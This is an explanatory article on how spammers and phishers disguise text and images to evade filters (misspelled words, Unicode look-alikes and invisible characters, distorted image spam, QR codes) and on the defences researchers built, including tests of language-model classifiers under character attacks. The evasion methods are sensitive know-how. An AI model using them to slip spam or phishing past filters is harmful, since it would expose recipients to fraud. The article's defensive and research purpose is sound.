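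Other disguises interfere with an earlier step, in which the filter splits the message into tokens. The filter may read "V i a g r a" as six separate tokens. Spammers have also put formatting tags between the letters of a word. The mail program doesn't display the tags, so the reader sees an ordinary word, but a filter that works on the raw code finds only fragments.

A filter can learn to recognize a disguise that spammers reuse. Lee and Ng pointed out in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model* (2005) that after a few spams offering a "mort gage", naive Bayes will learn that "mort" and "gage" are signs of spam. But they thought it unlikely that a filter could learn every disguise this way, because the number of possible disguises is practically unlimited.

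### Counting the spellings

Rob Cockerham of Sacramento tried to count them for one word. His web page announced that there are 600,426,974,379,824,381,952 ways to spell Viagra, and Brian Hayes checked the claim in his American Scientist article. Cockerham began by listing characters that could stand in for each letter. He found 12 for the I, for example, including the numeral 1, a vertical bar and several accented letters. Multiplying the options for V, I, A, G, R and A gives

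3 × 12 × 17 × 2 × 3 × 17 = 62,424 spellings.

The rest of his total comes from insertions, as in "V_i_a_g_r_a". Cockerham allowed an extra character before the word, after it and in each of the five gaps between letters. Each of these seven places can hold any of 192 printable characters, so the total becomes 192⁷ × 62,424, or about 6 × 10²⁰.

Hayes accepted the substitutions because even an odd spelling can be readable if the rest of the message gives enough clues. He rejected the larger figure because random insertions mostly produce unreadable strings, which he compared to swearing in cartoons. He added that if a spammer could insert any number of characters anywhere, even "vicar general" would count as a spelling of Viagra, because it contains the right letters in order.

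He objected that an unreadable spelling doesn't deliver the spammer's message. He suggested limiting the insertions to spaces and punctuation, allowing doubled letters as in "Viiaggra", and estimated that this would give a million or more spellings. That estimate seems safe, because allowing either a hyphen or nothing in each of the five gaps between letters already multiplies 62,424 by 2⁵, which gives almost two million, though not all of those would be easy to read.

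### What arrived in one mailbox

A short program could spell a word differently for every recipient. Hayes sketched a grammar for such a program and suggested refinements, such as replacing G with "6" among capital letters and with "9" among lowercase ones. A filter would probably never see the same spelling twice, so learning individual spellings would be useless.

To find out whether spammers used such programs, Hayes read about 10,000 of the spam messages sent to him and listed every misspelling of Viagra, leaving out words disguised with formatting tags. He found 113 spellings, then searched for them in all 88,324 spam messages he had received over three years.

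If spammers generated spellings at random, many should occur only once, but Hayes found just a few that did. Three of them, "VtAGGReA", "VttAGGRA" and "VtAGGjRA", looked like the work of one program and arrived within a few days of each other in June 2006. Nothing similar turned up afterwards. More typically, a spammer chose a spelling, mailed it repeatedly for a few months and then stopped using it for a while. "V1agra" appeared more than 400 times. Several spellings tended to appear and disappear together, so Hayes inferred that a few individuals were sending most of the pill spam.

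The most common spellings by far were "Viagra", "viagra" and "VIAGRA". This puzzled Hayes, because the thousands of undisguised messages were wasted if spammers needed disguises to pass the filters, and the disguises were wasted effort if they didn't. His own filter sent nearly all of this spam to the junk folder, regardless of spelling.

The evidence comes from one man's mail. He could search only for spellings he had already noticed, so he would have missed one-off spellings in the roughly 78,000 messages he did not read. Still, if random generators had been in wide use, the 10,000 messages he read would have been full of one-offs. Spammers mostly reused about a hundred of at least a million available spellings, so a filter that learned from recent mail could keep up.

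### When the disguise gives the spam away

According to the American Scientist article, Graham argued that many disguises make spam more conspicuous. Few people put a 1 or an @ in the middle of a word when writing to friends. Once "V1agra" has appeared often enough for a filter to count it, the token gets the maximum spam probability of 0.99, because it never occurs in legitimate mail. Plain "Viagra" might occur in legitimate mail, in a joke or a news story, so its spam probability could be lower.

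This works for a spelling that appears 400 times, but to catch one that appears once, a filter needs some general sign of disguise. Lee and Ng tried to build a detector from such signs, using non-alphabetic characters inside words, average word length, words missing from a dictionary and the number of tokens. They trained it on 100 lines of text and tested it on a set in which half the lines were disguised. It classified 70% of the lines correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. By their figures, it missed 44% of the disguised lines and wrongly flagged 16% of the ordinary ones.

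Ordinary email contained many things that resemble disguise, such as typing errors, emoticons, odd web addresses and unfamiliar names. A more elaborate detector, which compared a model of disguised text with a model of normal text, reached 84%. These tests were small, and a filter could give signs of disguise a moderate weight and add them to the evidence from other words, rather than rely on them alone. But that may not make up for the loss of a word like "Viagra", and Lee and Ng concluded that a filter should try to recover the original word.

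### Recovering the intended word

The simplest way to recover a disguised word is *normalisation*, in which a program converts each suspicious character to the letter it probably represents, such as "@" to "a", before the filter splits the text into words. This handles single-character substitutions but not missing letters, and some characters are ambiguous. For example, a "1" may stand for an "i" or an "l".

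Hand-written patterns can be more flexible. A pattern for "viagra" might accept any of several characters in each position, with optional punctuation between them. SpamAssassin had patterns produced by a tool called CMOScript. Lee and Ng tried the tool on 12 disguises from real spam, and it failed on 6. It worked poorly on words with added or missing letters. Someone also has to keep such patterns up to date.

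Lee and Ng's own method reconstructs what the spammer was trying to write. It uses a *hidden Markov model*, a standard tool in speech recognition that treats visible symbols as the output of a process nobody can observe directly. Here the visible symbols are the characters in the email and the hidden process is a writer going through the letters of an intended word. At each step he can do one of three things:

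- move on to the next letter and print a character for it, perhaps a disguised one;
- stay on the same letter and print an extra character;
- move on without printing anything, which leaves a letter out.

The intended words come from a dictionary of 45,475 entries, arranged as a tree in which words with the same beginning share a branch. The dictionary is necessary because otherwise "mortg3ge" could just as well be a disguise for "mortgege" or "mortgige". At each fork, the model chooses a branch in proportion to how often the words on it occur in email. When these proportions are multiplied along the whole path, everything cancels except the frequency of the word at the end. The probability of a path is therefore

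frequency of the word × probability of each move × probability of each printed character.

For "m0rt.gage", the path through "mortgage" replaces the o with a zero and inserts a full stop after the t. Both are common tricks, so the path gets a fairly high probability. A different word would need several unlikely substitutions. The Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable path without listing them all. Because the writer can also insert or leave out spaces, the method treats them like other characters and works out where words begin and end.

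The model has to know how likely a spammer is to print a character c when he means the letter x. Lee and Ng had only 160 lines of hand-corrected spam to learn this from, far too few to count every combination, so they estimated it from resemblances:

P(c | x) = exp[Σ λₖ fₖ(c, x)] / Σ exp[Σ λₖ fₖ(c′, x)]

The outer sum in the denominator runs over all characters c′. Each f measures one kind of similarity, such as whether c and x are the same character, look alike or sound alike. Each λ is a weight learned from the corrected spam. As a result, the model can decode "<" as "c" even if no spammer in the training data used it that way.

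Lee and Ng first tried 60 spellings of "viagra" from Cockerham's website, and the model recovered 59. The exception was "viaverga", which it read as "via verge". They then tested it on 606 new lines of real spam containing 849 disguised words:

| Disguise | Words recovered | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted characters | 408 | 425 | 96% |
| Substituted characters | 160 | 176 | 91% |
| Misspelling | 268 | 293 | 91% |
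| Added or missing spaces | 65 | 68 | 96% |
| All disguised words | 796 | 849 | 94% |

Some words used more than one disguise, so the rows overlap. The spammers in this sample mostly inserted junk characters between letters. Half of the words were disguised this way, and a version of the model that had no information about which characters look or sound alike still recovered 93%.

The model was worse with words outside its dictionary. It turned "Panasonic" into "pan sonic" and "Kournikova" into "our nikolai". Lee and Ng built a second version that could also spell out unknown words from common pairs of letters. The second version got more words right overall but recovered only 781 of the disguised ones. They therefore thought the first version might be good enough for spam, where most of the words that matter are in the dictionary.

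It was also slow. Even after they made it discard unpromising paths early, it processed 240 characters a second, so an email of 2,400 characters took ten seconds. That would have been a serious obstacle for a large mail service in 2005. They also did not test whether a spam filter caught more spam after the decoding. Recovering spelling does not help against a spammer who writes "the little blue pill", or against coded vocabulary on social media, where every word is spelled normally.

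### Look-alike and invisible characters

Lee and Ng's model covered 70 characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character computers can display, had 143,859 when *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) examined how attackers could use it to disguise text. Many of these characters look alike. The Cyrillic "а" is indistinguishable from the Latin "a" in most fonts, but a computer stores it as a different number, so "viagra" with a Cyrillic "а" is a new token.

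Boucher and colleagues tested look-alikes, or *homoglyphs*, along with three other disguises:

- *invisible characters*, such as the zero-width space, which take up no room on the screen but can split a word in two for the filter;
- *reordering characters*, meant for mixing Arabic or Hebrew with English, which let a sender store text backwards and still display it the right way round;
- *deletion characters*, such as a backspace, which remove a stray letter from the display but leave it in the stored text.

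Hayes's objection to the very large count doesn't apply to words disguised with zero-width characters, because the reader sees an ordinary word. *Fall of Giants* (2021) lists 24 such characters that an attacker could use. Putting one of them, or nothing, in each of the five gaps in "viagra" gives 25⁵, or almost ten million, versions that look the same. If several are allowed in a row, the number of versions has no practical limit.

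Scammers discovered this before the researchers did. Boucher and colleagues cite a 2018 discussion among SpamAssassin's developers about zero-width characters in sextortion scams, which threaten to publish compromising material. *Fall of Giants* describes a phishing campaign that the security firm Avanan discovered late that year. The attackers hid zero-width characters in web addresses to get them past Microsoft Office 365's protections.

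Boucher and colleagues took 250 abusive sentences from Wikipedia discussions and disguised them with up to five changes each. A search program tried different positions and characters, and kept the versions that most reduced the abuse score from an IBM classifier. Look-alike characters, reordering and deletion reduced the classifier's performance by up to 75%. For one insult, the classifier's estimated probability of toxicity fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Invisible characters had no effect, probably because IBM's software discarded them before classifying the text.

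Most spammers don't see a filter's scores, so their search is harder than this one, but the difference may be small. On a different task, judging whether one sentence contradicts another, attacks that used only the final verdict succeeded up to 79.6% of the time, compared with 80.0% for attacks that used the scores.

IBM's result also suggests that some of the defences are easy. A filter can delete invisible characters, apply the backspaces and put reordered text back into the order the reader sees. It can't reject every message that contains reordering characters, because an Arabic newspaper may need them to quote an English phrase. Look-alikes are harder, because someone has to decide which of the many thousands of characters resemble each other. The Unicode Consortium publishes lists of look-alikes.

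A more general defence is to render the text as an image and read it back with optical character recognition (OCR), so that the classifier works from what a person would see. Boucher and colleagues tried this on a translation system, and it stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most that used look-alike characters. But OCR also misread some normal text, and the quality of ordinary translations fell by 6.2%.

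Graham's point applies strongly to look-alike letters, because people type "teh" by accident but hardly anyone accidentally puts a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) cites experiments in several languages in which look-alikes evaded detectors of machine-written text at least half the time. However, a program that checked the text first could easily find and undo the substitutions.

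### Google's text encoder

A designer can build a classifier that is less sensitive to spelling instead of cleaning up the text first. Google did this for Gmail with RETVec, a *vectorizer*, which turns text into numbers for a neural network. Most vectorizers look up each word or fragment of a word in a fixed vocabulary, so a small change in spelling can lead to completely different entries.

*RETVec* (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) encodes words character by character, without a vocabulary. It writes each character's Unicode number as 24 binary digits, for up to 16 characters per word, and a small neural network compresses these 384 digits into 256 numbers. Bursztein and colleagues trained the network on 88.8 million distinct words from 157 languages, plus some random strings. They made 16 versions of each word that could contain typing errors, and trained the network to give similar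 numbers to versions of the same word and different numbers to different words. "V1agra" should therefore get numbers close to those for "Viagra", even if it never appeared in the spam filter's training data.

This is proactive defence, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular disguise will fail. When Bursztein and colleagues attacked a small news classifier by changing characters, 44.8% of the attacks succeeded when the classifier used RETVec, and 71.3% when it used SentencePiece, a common vectorizer that splits words into fragments.

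Google (2023) announced that replacing the previous vectorizer in Gmail's spam classifier had improved the spam detection rate by 38% and reduced false positives by 19.4%, while the model needed 83% less computing on Google's specialised chips. The 38% is a share of the spam that the old version would have missed, not an increase in all the spam Gmail blocks. In the research paper's tests on Google's internal data, with 0.80% false positives, recall rose by about 0.51 percentage points, which amounted to 38% of the missed spam.

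Together these numbers imply that the old version missed about 134 spams in 10,000 and the new one about 83. The improvement is worthwhile for a service of Gmail's size, but the old version already caught nearly 99% of spam. All the figures come from Google, which didn't say how much of the newly caught spam contained disguised words.

### Tests on newer classifiers

*Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues, 2026) compared older and newer classifiers on scam text messages in English and Swahili. Random Forest and XGBoost used word counts. CNN+BiLSTM, a neural network, considered context but still treated each word as a single unit. mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, language models pretrained on many languages, broke unfamiliar words into familiar fragments. The table shows how much each classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell under the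 heaviest attacks.

| Classifier | Loss from disguised characters | Loss from altered spacing |
|---|---|---|
| Random Forest | 95% | 89% |
| XGBoost | 99% | 91% |
| CNN+BiLSTM | 49% | 72% |
| mBERT | 15% | 32% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 23% | 35% |

For the first three models, Google's Gemini rewrote messages without any knowledge of the classifier. The two language models lost less than 3% under this attack, so Chiuseni and colleagues instead disguised the ten fragments that received the most attention in each model. A spammer who can't look inside the model would therefore probably do worse against these two than the table suggests. Altered spacing, one of the oldest tricks in spam, hurt them more than disguised characters did.

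The gap between old and new is probably too wide to be due to chance, but the exact percentages are uncertain. Only about 71 of the test messages were scams, and the researchers checked only a sample of the rewritten messages to see whether people could still read them. They suggest converting look-alike characters back to ordinary letters before classification but haven't tested this.

Other language models have had more trouble with look-alikes. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a test of a detector of machine-written text built on RoBERTa, a language model related to XLM-RoBERTa. When 5% of the characters were replaced, about 15 per text, 13% of the samples escaped detection. At 20%, 41% escaped, and replacing more made no further difference. Someone passing off machine-written text has a different aim from a spammer, but the weakness is the same,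 because look-alikes turn common fragments into rare or unknown ones.

Much larger models may cope better. *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025) tested GPT-4, DeepSeek, Llama 2 and Mixtral as filters for text-message spam. The test altered 300 spam messages with extra spaces, single-character changes to common spam words, look-alike characters and invisible characters. Most of the models held up without special training, and further training on labelled spam made them more robust. These models are now old. They also had trouble with undisguised spam. GPT-4 missed 14.31% of it when given only a description of the task.

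There is less evidence for email. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude-4 and Grok-3, but only five messages in its sample contained strange characters, all produced accidentally by old mail systems. The models classified these messages correctly in 42 of 45 attempts, which is little evidence of how they would handle an attacker who chooses characters to deceive them.

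Defenders also have a new way to detect disguised words, based on how language models split up text. The models' tokenizers keep common words whole and break unusual strings into short pieces, so disguised text has fewer characters per token. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes using this ratio to filter disguised instructions to chatbots. In tests on 19,816 examples of each kind, the average ratio differed clearly between normal text and text with numbers for letters, as in "V14gr4". However, those examples were disguised throughout. A spammer who disguises only the name of the pill would barely change the average for his message. A filter would therefore have to check the ratio a few words at a time, where ordinary typing errors and foreign names would also stand out.

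## Spam sent as pictures

Between about 2005 and 2008, many spammers put the whole advertisement into a picture. Most mail programs displayed attached pictures automatically, so recipients saw the advertisement when they opened the message, but a filter that scored words had none of its text to score. Misspelling a word such as "Viagra" still leaves the filter some text to analyze.

According to *Image Spam Filters Based on Optical Character Recognition (OCR) Techniques* (2017), Graham-Cumming reported the first spam sent as a picture in 2003. Within three years it was common. Fumera, Pillai and Roli (2006), in *Spam Filtering Based On The Analysis Of Text Information Embedded Into Images*, found pictures in 4% of the spam they received between October 2004 and August 2005, and in 25% of what they received between April and August 2006. In a public archive of spam, the share rose more slowly,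 from 9% in 2005 to 17% in the first half of 2006. Wang, Josephson and colleagues, in *Filtering Image Spam with Near-Duplicate Detection*, cite industry figures that put picture spam at 10% of all spam at the start of 2006 and 35% at the end.

### What the filter had left to read

The text of these messages was often harmless or random. The invented message "Sorry, madam: very valuable investment" scored 3.76 as text. If the sender moves "madam", "valuable" and "investment" into a picture and leaves only "sorry" and "very" as text, the score falls to −4.17, a 1.5% chance of spam, because the text no longer contains a sales pitch for the good words to outweigh.

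The picture version of a spam has none of the original text, so it would not have helped to prove that the filter would still block the original after the sender changed any three of its words. Retraining a text filter also has a limit, because a spam picture and a friend's holiday photo can arrive with the same line or two of text, and a filter that checks only text has to treat them alike.

Fumera and colleagues found that even when spammers sent their message as a picture, the text around it often contained enough of a sales pitch to identify the email as spam.

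### Shares in small companies

Pictures suited spam that promoted shares. The reader only has to remember a company's name or trading symbol, which fits easily in a picture. A spammer selling pills has to send the buyer to a website, and a filter can check the link against a list of known spam sites.

Virus Bulletin's *SEC halts trading in spammed stocks* (2007) explains how the senders made money. They bought cheap shares, sent emails predicting a sharp rise, and sold once recipients' buying had pushed up the price. They preferred companies whose shares weren't listed on an exchange, because fewer rules applied. The companies were usually not involved.

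The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2007), which regulates the American stock market, gave Apparel Manufacturing Associates as one example in a press release. On Friday 15 December 2006, investors traded 3,500 of the company's shares, and the price closed at 6 cents. Over the weekend, spammers sent emails promising to take the price "all the way to $1.00". On Monday, trading rose to 484,568 shares and the price passed 19 cents. It reached 45 cents two days later and was back to 10 cents by 27 December. The sums were fairly small, since Monday's trading would have come to about $92,000 even if every share had sold for 19 cents. But the SEC also gave an estimate of 100 million such emails a week, and a sender could repeat the trick with another company.

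Nobody seems to have published a careful count of image spam by product advertised, but research from the time suggests that much of it advertised shares. When Biggio and his co-workers at the University of Cagliari needed a typical spam picture for an experiment, they made one containing the words "stock" and "company".

### Reading the pictures

The obvious answer was to run OCR on each picture and give the resulting words to the filter. A SpamAssassin plug-in already did a simple version of this by checking the words against a list of keywords. Fumera and colleagues instead gave the words to a support vector machine trained on the ordinary text of spam and legitimate emails. The table shows how much of the image spam in their own mail the classifier missed, depending on the text it used and the highest false positive rate they allowed when setting the threshold.

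| False positives allowed | Email text only | Email and picture text | Picture text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.7% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| 3% | 14.3% | 8.4% | 8.0% |
| 1% | 36.9% | 25.3% | 19.0% |

Reading the pictures reduced missed spam by about a third to a half. Ignoring the email text worked even better at the strictest setting, presumably because spammers had included some of that text to mislead the filter.

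The researchers also typed out the words in the pictures by hand to see how much the OCR program's mistakes mattered. The mistakes hardly mattered, and sometimes the filter did slightly worse with the hand-typed text. The program had misread some financial words that also occurred in the legitimate emails, which came from the energy company Enron. When those words were typed correctly, the spam looked more like Enron's business mail.

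None of the legitimate emails in the experiment contained a picture, so reading pictures could help the filter catch spam but could not cause a false positive. A real mail service would also have to read pictures in legitimate email, such as invoices, newsletters and screenshots.

OCR was also slow. Fumera and colleagues suggested using it only when quicker checks were inconclusive, and storing each picture's text alongside a digital fingerprint of the picture so that the filter wouldn't have to read identical copies again. Spammers could get around the second measure by altering a few pixels in every copy, which changed its fingerprint.

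The researchers wrote that spammers were not yet distorting the text in their pictures. They expected this to change but saw no immediate concern. Their paper appeared in December 2006. The spam that Wang and colleagues collected from that month on already had wavy, rotated and deformed letters.

### Noise, crooked letters and cuts

Spammers borrowed these distortions from CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. In *Evading SpamAssassin with obfuscated text images*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2007) measured how well the distortions worked. They took 1,779 real spam emails with pictures and replaced each picture with one of their own, full of words from the SpamAssassin plug-in's keyword list. The plug-in recognised every picture when the text was undistorted.

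They then distorted the picture in three ways that they had seen in real spam, increasing the strength in ten steps up to a maximum at which people could still read it:

- random colours for every pixel of the text, on a background of randomly coloured dashes;
- letters shifted up or down, on a background of random coloured shapes;
- thin lines in the background colour, which cut the letters into pieces.

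With the distortions at full strength, the plug-in recognised none of the pictures with random colours or cut letters, and about 66% of those with shifted letters. Random colours were effective against it even at low strength. Cutting letters had little effect until the cuts passed 80% of the maximum, when detection fell sharply.

SpamAssassin as a whole did much better than its plug-in. It adds up points from many rules and blocks a message that reaches five. A keyword in a picture added three points, so the plug-in could not block a message alone, but other rules could add up to five without it. With its naive Bayes classifier and internet checks switched on, SpamAssassin caught between 75% and 90% of the spam whose pictures had evaded the plug-in.

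The results were similar on the original pictures, a set that included another 253 emails with several pictures each. SpamAssassin caught 80.8% without the plug-in and 86.8% with it. The plug-in recognised about a quarter of the emails, but other rules had already caught most of those. When the researchers switched off both the Bayes classifier and the internet checks, SpamAssassin caught 31.6% without the plug-in and 41.3% with it.

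So the spammers had taken the sales pitch out of the text, but the filter could still use the headers, the sending address and often some suspicious words as evidence. The rates may overstate how well the filter works, because the Bayes classifier had learned about spam from the researchers' own mailboxes and about legitimate mail from Enron's. A message to an Italian engineering department could look unlike Enron mail for reasons unrelated to spam. The experiment also tested only spam, so it doesn't show how much legitimate mail the same settings would have blocked.

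Better OCR software would have read more of the distorted text, as Biggio and colleagues acknowledge, but it would also have needed more computing time.

### Looking at the picture instead of its words

A filter can also classify a picture without reading the text in it. Wang and colleagues cite two early classifiers that looked for features such as blocks of text and computer-drawn graphics. One caught about 85% of spam pictures with a false positive rate of 15%, and the other caught 81% with a rate of 1%. Wang and colleagues thought both rates were much too high for real use.

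Filters also had to be fast. In 2007 Dredze and colleagues proposed a classifier that chose its features partly for how quickly a program could compute them. *High Speed Image Part Recognition* (2007), a presentation by the anti-spam company COMDOM Software, notes that there were nine features, including whether the file's format matched its description. The company objected that such a classifier learns about the file rather than the picture in it. This is a serious weakness, because a spammer trying to avoid detection can save the same picture in a different format without changing what the reader sees.

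*Image Spam Filtering Using Visual Information* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2007) looks for the distortion that spammers use to defeat OCR. The method converts the picture to black and white and checks for broken letters, letters that have run together, and specks that interfere with them. Graham made a similar point when he remarked that "V1agra" is more suspicious than "Viagra". OCR can read clean text, and distortion strong enough to defeat OCR is itself a sign of spam. A companion paper, *Image Spam Filtering by Content Obscuring Detection*, describes its evaluation as preliminary, and both papers tested the idea only on the researchers' personal collection.

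The two checks are also useful against different senders. A phishing email has to look as if it came from a bank, so its author can't cover it with coloured specks. Biggio and colleagues therefore thought OCR would remain useful against phishing even after it stopped working on most advertisements.

### Matching copies of the same picture

Wang and colleagues started from the way spammers produced their pictures. A spammer designed one template, distorted it to defeat OCR, and then had a program make a slightly different version for each recipient, for example by moving the text, adding dots or a frame, or changing the font. In theory he could have drawn a completely new picture every time. But he had millions of messages to send, so he made the pictures from one template, though nothing required him to, and a filter could measure how far each copy was from the others.

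Their system needs at least one picture from each batch that some other method has identified as spam, such as a user's report or a dummy account set up to attract spam. It describes the picture as a list of numbers. The simplest list, a colour histogram, records the share of the picture that falls into each of 64 colour ranges. Virus Bulletin's *The medium or the message?* (2006) had already described a filter based on such histograms. The distance between pictures X and Y is the sum of the differences:

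d(X, Y) = Σ |Xᵢ − Yᵢ|

The system then measures the distance from the known spam to each of 100,000 legitimate pictures and uses the smallest distance as the threshold. Any new picture closer to the spam than that counts as a copy.

For example, suppose a spam picture is 80% white, 15% blue and 5% red, and the nearest legitimate picture is at a distance of 0.25. If the spammer adds grey dots that change 2% of the picture from white to grey, the copy is at a distance of 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04 from the original, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer instead changes the blue text to green, the distance is 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.30, and the copy gets through.

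To make this harder, the researchers added two more filters. One compared blurred, low-resolution versions of the pictures, and the other compared the directions of edges within the pictures. They tested all three filters on 1,071 spam pictures from seven email accounts, which they had sorted by hand into 178 batches, and on 10 million photographs from Flickr.

| Rule for blocking a picture | Spam caught | Flickr photos blocked |
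|---|---|---|
| Colour filter alone | 84.7% | 8,655 |
| Low-resolution filter alone | 82.3% | 2,393 |
| Edge filter alone | 81.6% | 6,360 |
| Any of the three | 96.1% | 17,336 |
| At least two of the three | 88.9% | 72 |
| All three | 63.6% | 0 |

Requiring two filters to agree caught more spam than any single filter and blocked only 72 photographs in 10 million. That number probably understates how often the method would block legitimate pictures. Spam pictures were mostly text, so the legitimate pictures most likely to resemble them were logos, scanned letters and screenshots, which are rare on a website for photographs. The researchers also excluded any spam picture if their collection held no others from the same batch, even though the method can't catch the first picture of a batch.

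About three quarters of the pictures the two-filter rule missed came from one group, in which the spammers had varied the position, the font and the colours of both text and background lines. The rule caught 63.7% of that group. Most spammers varied their pictures less, and Wang and colleagues thought this was because spammers had to keep the text readable.

Checking a picture with all three filters took less than 50 milliseconds on an ordinary computer of the time. Mail services could easily share the descriptions of known spam pictures, because each took up only 476 bytes. Yahoo patented a similar method in *Filter for blocking image-based spam*, although the patent doesn't show that the company used it.

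### Why the wave receded

Spammers had largely stopped using pictures by about 2008. Filters, the cost of sending larger messages, action by the American regulator and a move to other kinds of file could each have contributed. It is easier to cast doubt on some of these explanations with evidence from the time than to prove any of them.

Filters improved, but SpamAssassin could already catch more than 80% of image spam in the months when such spam was most common. The wave continued anyway, perhaps because many mail services had not set up their filters so well. Virus Bulletin's *High-speed image part recognition*, which announced the COMDOM talk, mentions that many administrators simply restricted messages containing pictures, because OCR needed so much computing power. That inconvenienced ordinary users, but it would have reduced the audience for image spam however the spammer distorted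 the text.

The burden of sending larger messages is a less convincing explanation. COMDOM pointed out that distorting pictures made the spam larger and more complex. But most spam came from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and Wang and colleagues thought these gave spammers plenty of bandwidth and computing power. Larger messages would still have reduced the number each computer could send in an hour.

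In March 2007 the SEC suspended trading in 35 companies for ten business days, in what it called Operation Spamalot. A spammer who had bought shares in one of them could not sell at the peak he had created. After the suspension, brokers had to meet stricter information requirements before quoting prices again. A security company quoted in Computerwoche's *SEC suspends trading of 35 firms tied to spam* had tracked about 600 promoted shares over the previous year. The 35 were the most heavily promoted but made up only about 6% of these, and a spammer could switch to one of the others. The SEC's announcement came on the first day, so it contains no evidence about how spammers reacted.

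If the suspensions had ended the wave by making share spam unprofitable, the advertisements should have disappeared, but if filters had ended it, spammers should have moved them to another format. By September 2007 the announcement of the COMDOM talk was listing documents and PDF files alongside pictures as ways of carrying spam. This suggests that at least some senders had switched formats and kept sending spam, but the announcement didn't say what they advertised, so the suspensions may also have had an effect. The most likely explanation is that filters and outright blocking made pictures less useful while other files were still getting through. That advantage may not have lasted long, because the same announcement says that text in some of these files was relatively easy for a filter to extract.

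### QR codes and vector graphics

A sender can hide a web address in a picture by using a QR code, a square pattern that a phone's camera turns into a link. The email can then contain a harmless sentence and a picture, with no link for the filter to check. The recipient may also open the page on a personal phone, outside the protections on an office computer.

QR codes are easier for a filter to deal with than distorted text was in 2007. Spammers could distort letters because people could read them better than the OCR programs of the time. But the recipient's phone has to decode a QR code, so a sender who distorts it too much makes it unusable. A filter can decode it in the same way and check the address like any other link.

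The sender can still make the code hard to find by cutting it into two pictures that the mail program displays side by side, or by building it out of text characters. A filter that examines each attachment separately could miss both, so it would need to render the whole message as the recipient will see it and search that image for codes.

An SVG file stores a vector image as text instructions for drawing shapes, and it can also contain links and small programs. A filter can read the instructions, remove the programs and check the links. But if the sender draws each letter as a set of curves, the file contains no words, and the filter has to render the picture and use OCR. A mail service can also block SVG attachments completely. This stops less legitimate mail than blocking all pictures did in 2007, because people rarely send SVG files in ordinary correspondence.

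## Phishing emails and pages

A phisher poses as someone his victim trusts, such as a bank, an employer or a website where the victim has an account. A typical phishing email links to a web page that imitates the real login page and sends whatever the victim types there to the attacker. A phisher's payload restricts him more than an advertiser's does, because he has to pass for one particular organisation. Spammers who promoted shares, for example, could use almost any words or pictures that made a company seem promising.

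Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe phishing detection as a decision in two steps. First a detection system decides whether to show the page, and if it does, the user decides whether to believe it. The attacker's chance of success is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(page passes the detector) × P(user believes the page, given that it passes)

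Suppose 5% of a phisher's pages get through and 20% of the people who see one believe it, for a success rate of 1%. A disguise that gets half of the pages through but reduces belief to 10% raises the rate to 5%. If the disguise makes the page so odd that only 1% believe it, the rate is 0.5%, half of what it was without the disguise.

A phisher imitating a bank has to fool customers who know roughly what its login page looks like. In the terms used by Gilmer and colleagues, he needs an input that carries a payload and also looks unsuspicious to a human. Spammers face a similar trade-off, but their readers have no original to compare the message with. The phisher still has no assigned starting text, and he can choose another bank if one is too hard to imitate.

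### From the sender's address to the page

A phishing attempt has to pass several checks before the attacker gets the victim's password. The mail service can check whether the message comes from the domain it names as its sender. It can also score the text, but the wording may reveal little. An advertisement for pills has to mention pills, but a phisher can copy a genuine bank notice and change only the link. The phisher can also use look-alike letters or put the link in a QR code.

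A bank's web address is harder to copy than its emails or pages, because the bank controls its own domain. Phishers often put the bank's name somewhere else in the address and hope the reader won't notice where the actual domain begins. A detector can look for such addresses and can also check the page for password fields, brand names and links to the real bank.

Some detectors compare a page's appearance with the pages of well-known brands. A filter that scores words rates a faithful copy of a bank's page as legitimate, but a detector that compares both appearance and address can treat the resemblance as evidence of fraud if the address isn't the bank's. Graham's argument that the payload exposes the sender works better here than for text, because a phisher loses some victims if he makes the page look less like the original.

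Finally, the browser can look up the address in a *blocklist* of known phishing pages. Draganovic and colleagues note that blocklists cause almost no false positives but are useless against new pages.

### Google's page classifier

*Large-Scale Automatic Classification of Phishing Pages* (Whittaker, Ryner and Nazif, 2010) describes a classifier that Google put into operation in November 2008 to add pages to its blocklist automatically. Every day the classifier received about five million links from spam sent to Gmail users and about a thousand reports from users. It discarded links to 2,778 approved sites, opened the other pages in automated browsers, and scored each page using its address, hosting and content.

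The scoring method was logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each feature, much as the naive Bayes filter does for words. The published counts are enough to calculate naive Bayes weights for a few features. About 1.1% of the training pages were phishing, so the score starts well below zero.

| Evidence | Share of phishing pages | Share of other pages | Weight | Probability of phishing so far |
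|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | −4.49 | 1.1% |
| Password field | 86.9% | 17.5% | +1.61 | 5.3% |
| "paypal" among the page's most distinctive terms | 6.4% | 0.06% | +4.69 | 86% |
| Numerical address instead of a domain name | 2.3% | 0.36% | +1.84 | 97% |

Google's actual weights would differ, because logistic regression fits them all together, without assuming that the features are independent. But the table shows that a password field alone is weak evidence of phishing, because most phishing pages need one, but so do many legitimate pages.

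Long addresses were a stronger sign of phishing. Of the pages whose addresses had more than three parts in front of the domain, 98.5% were phishing. One campaign against an American bank accounted for about 51,000 of these 62,383 phishing pages, but without it the share would still be about 92%.

Phishing was so rare in the data that even a small false positive rate would have made the blocklist unreliable. If 1,000 of 100,000 pages are phishing, a classifier that catches 900 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest adds 99 legitimate pages to the list, so about one entry in ten is wrong. At the 3% false positive rate of an earlier research system, the list would contain 2,970 legitimate pages and 900 phishing pages.

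Google's classifier did much better than this. Whittaker and colleagues trained a version on data from mid-April to mid-July 2009 and tested it on pages from the first two weeks of August. It caught 15,585 of 16,967 phishing pages (91.9%) and wrongly flagged 166 of about 1.5 million other pages (0.01%). The live system retrained every day on roughly ten million pages from the previous three months.

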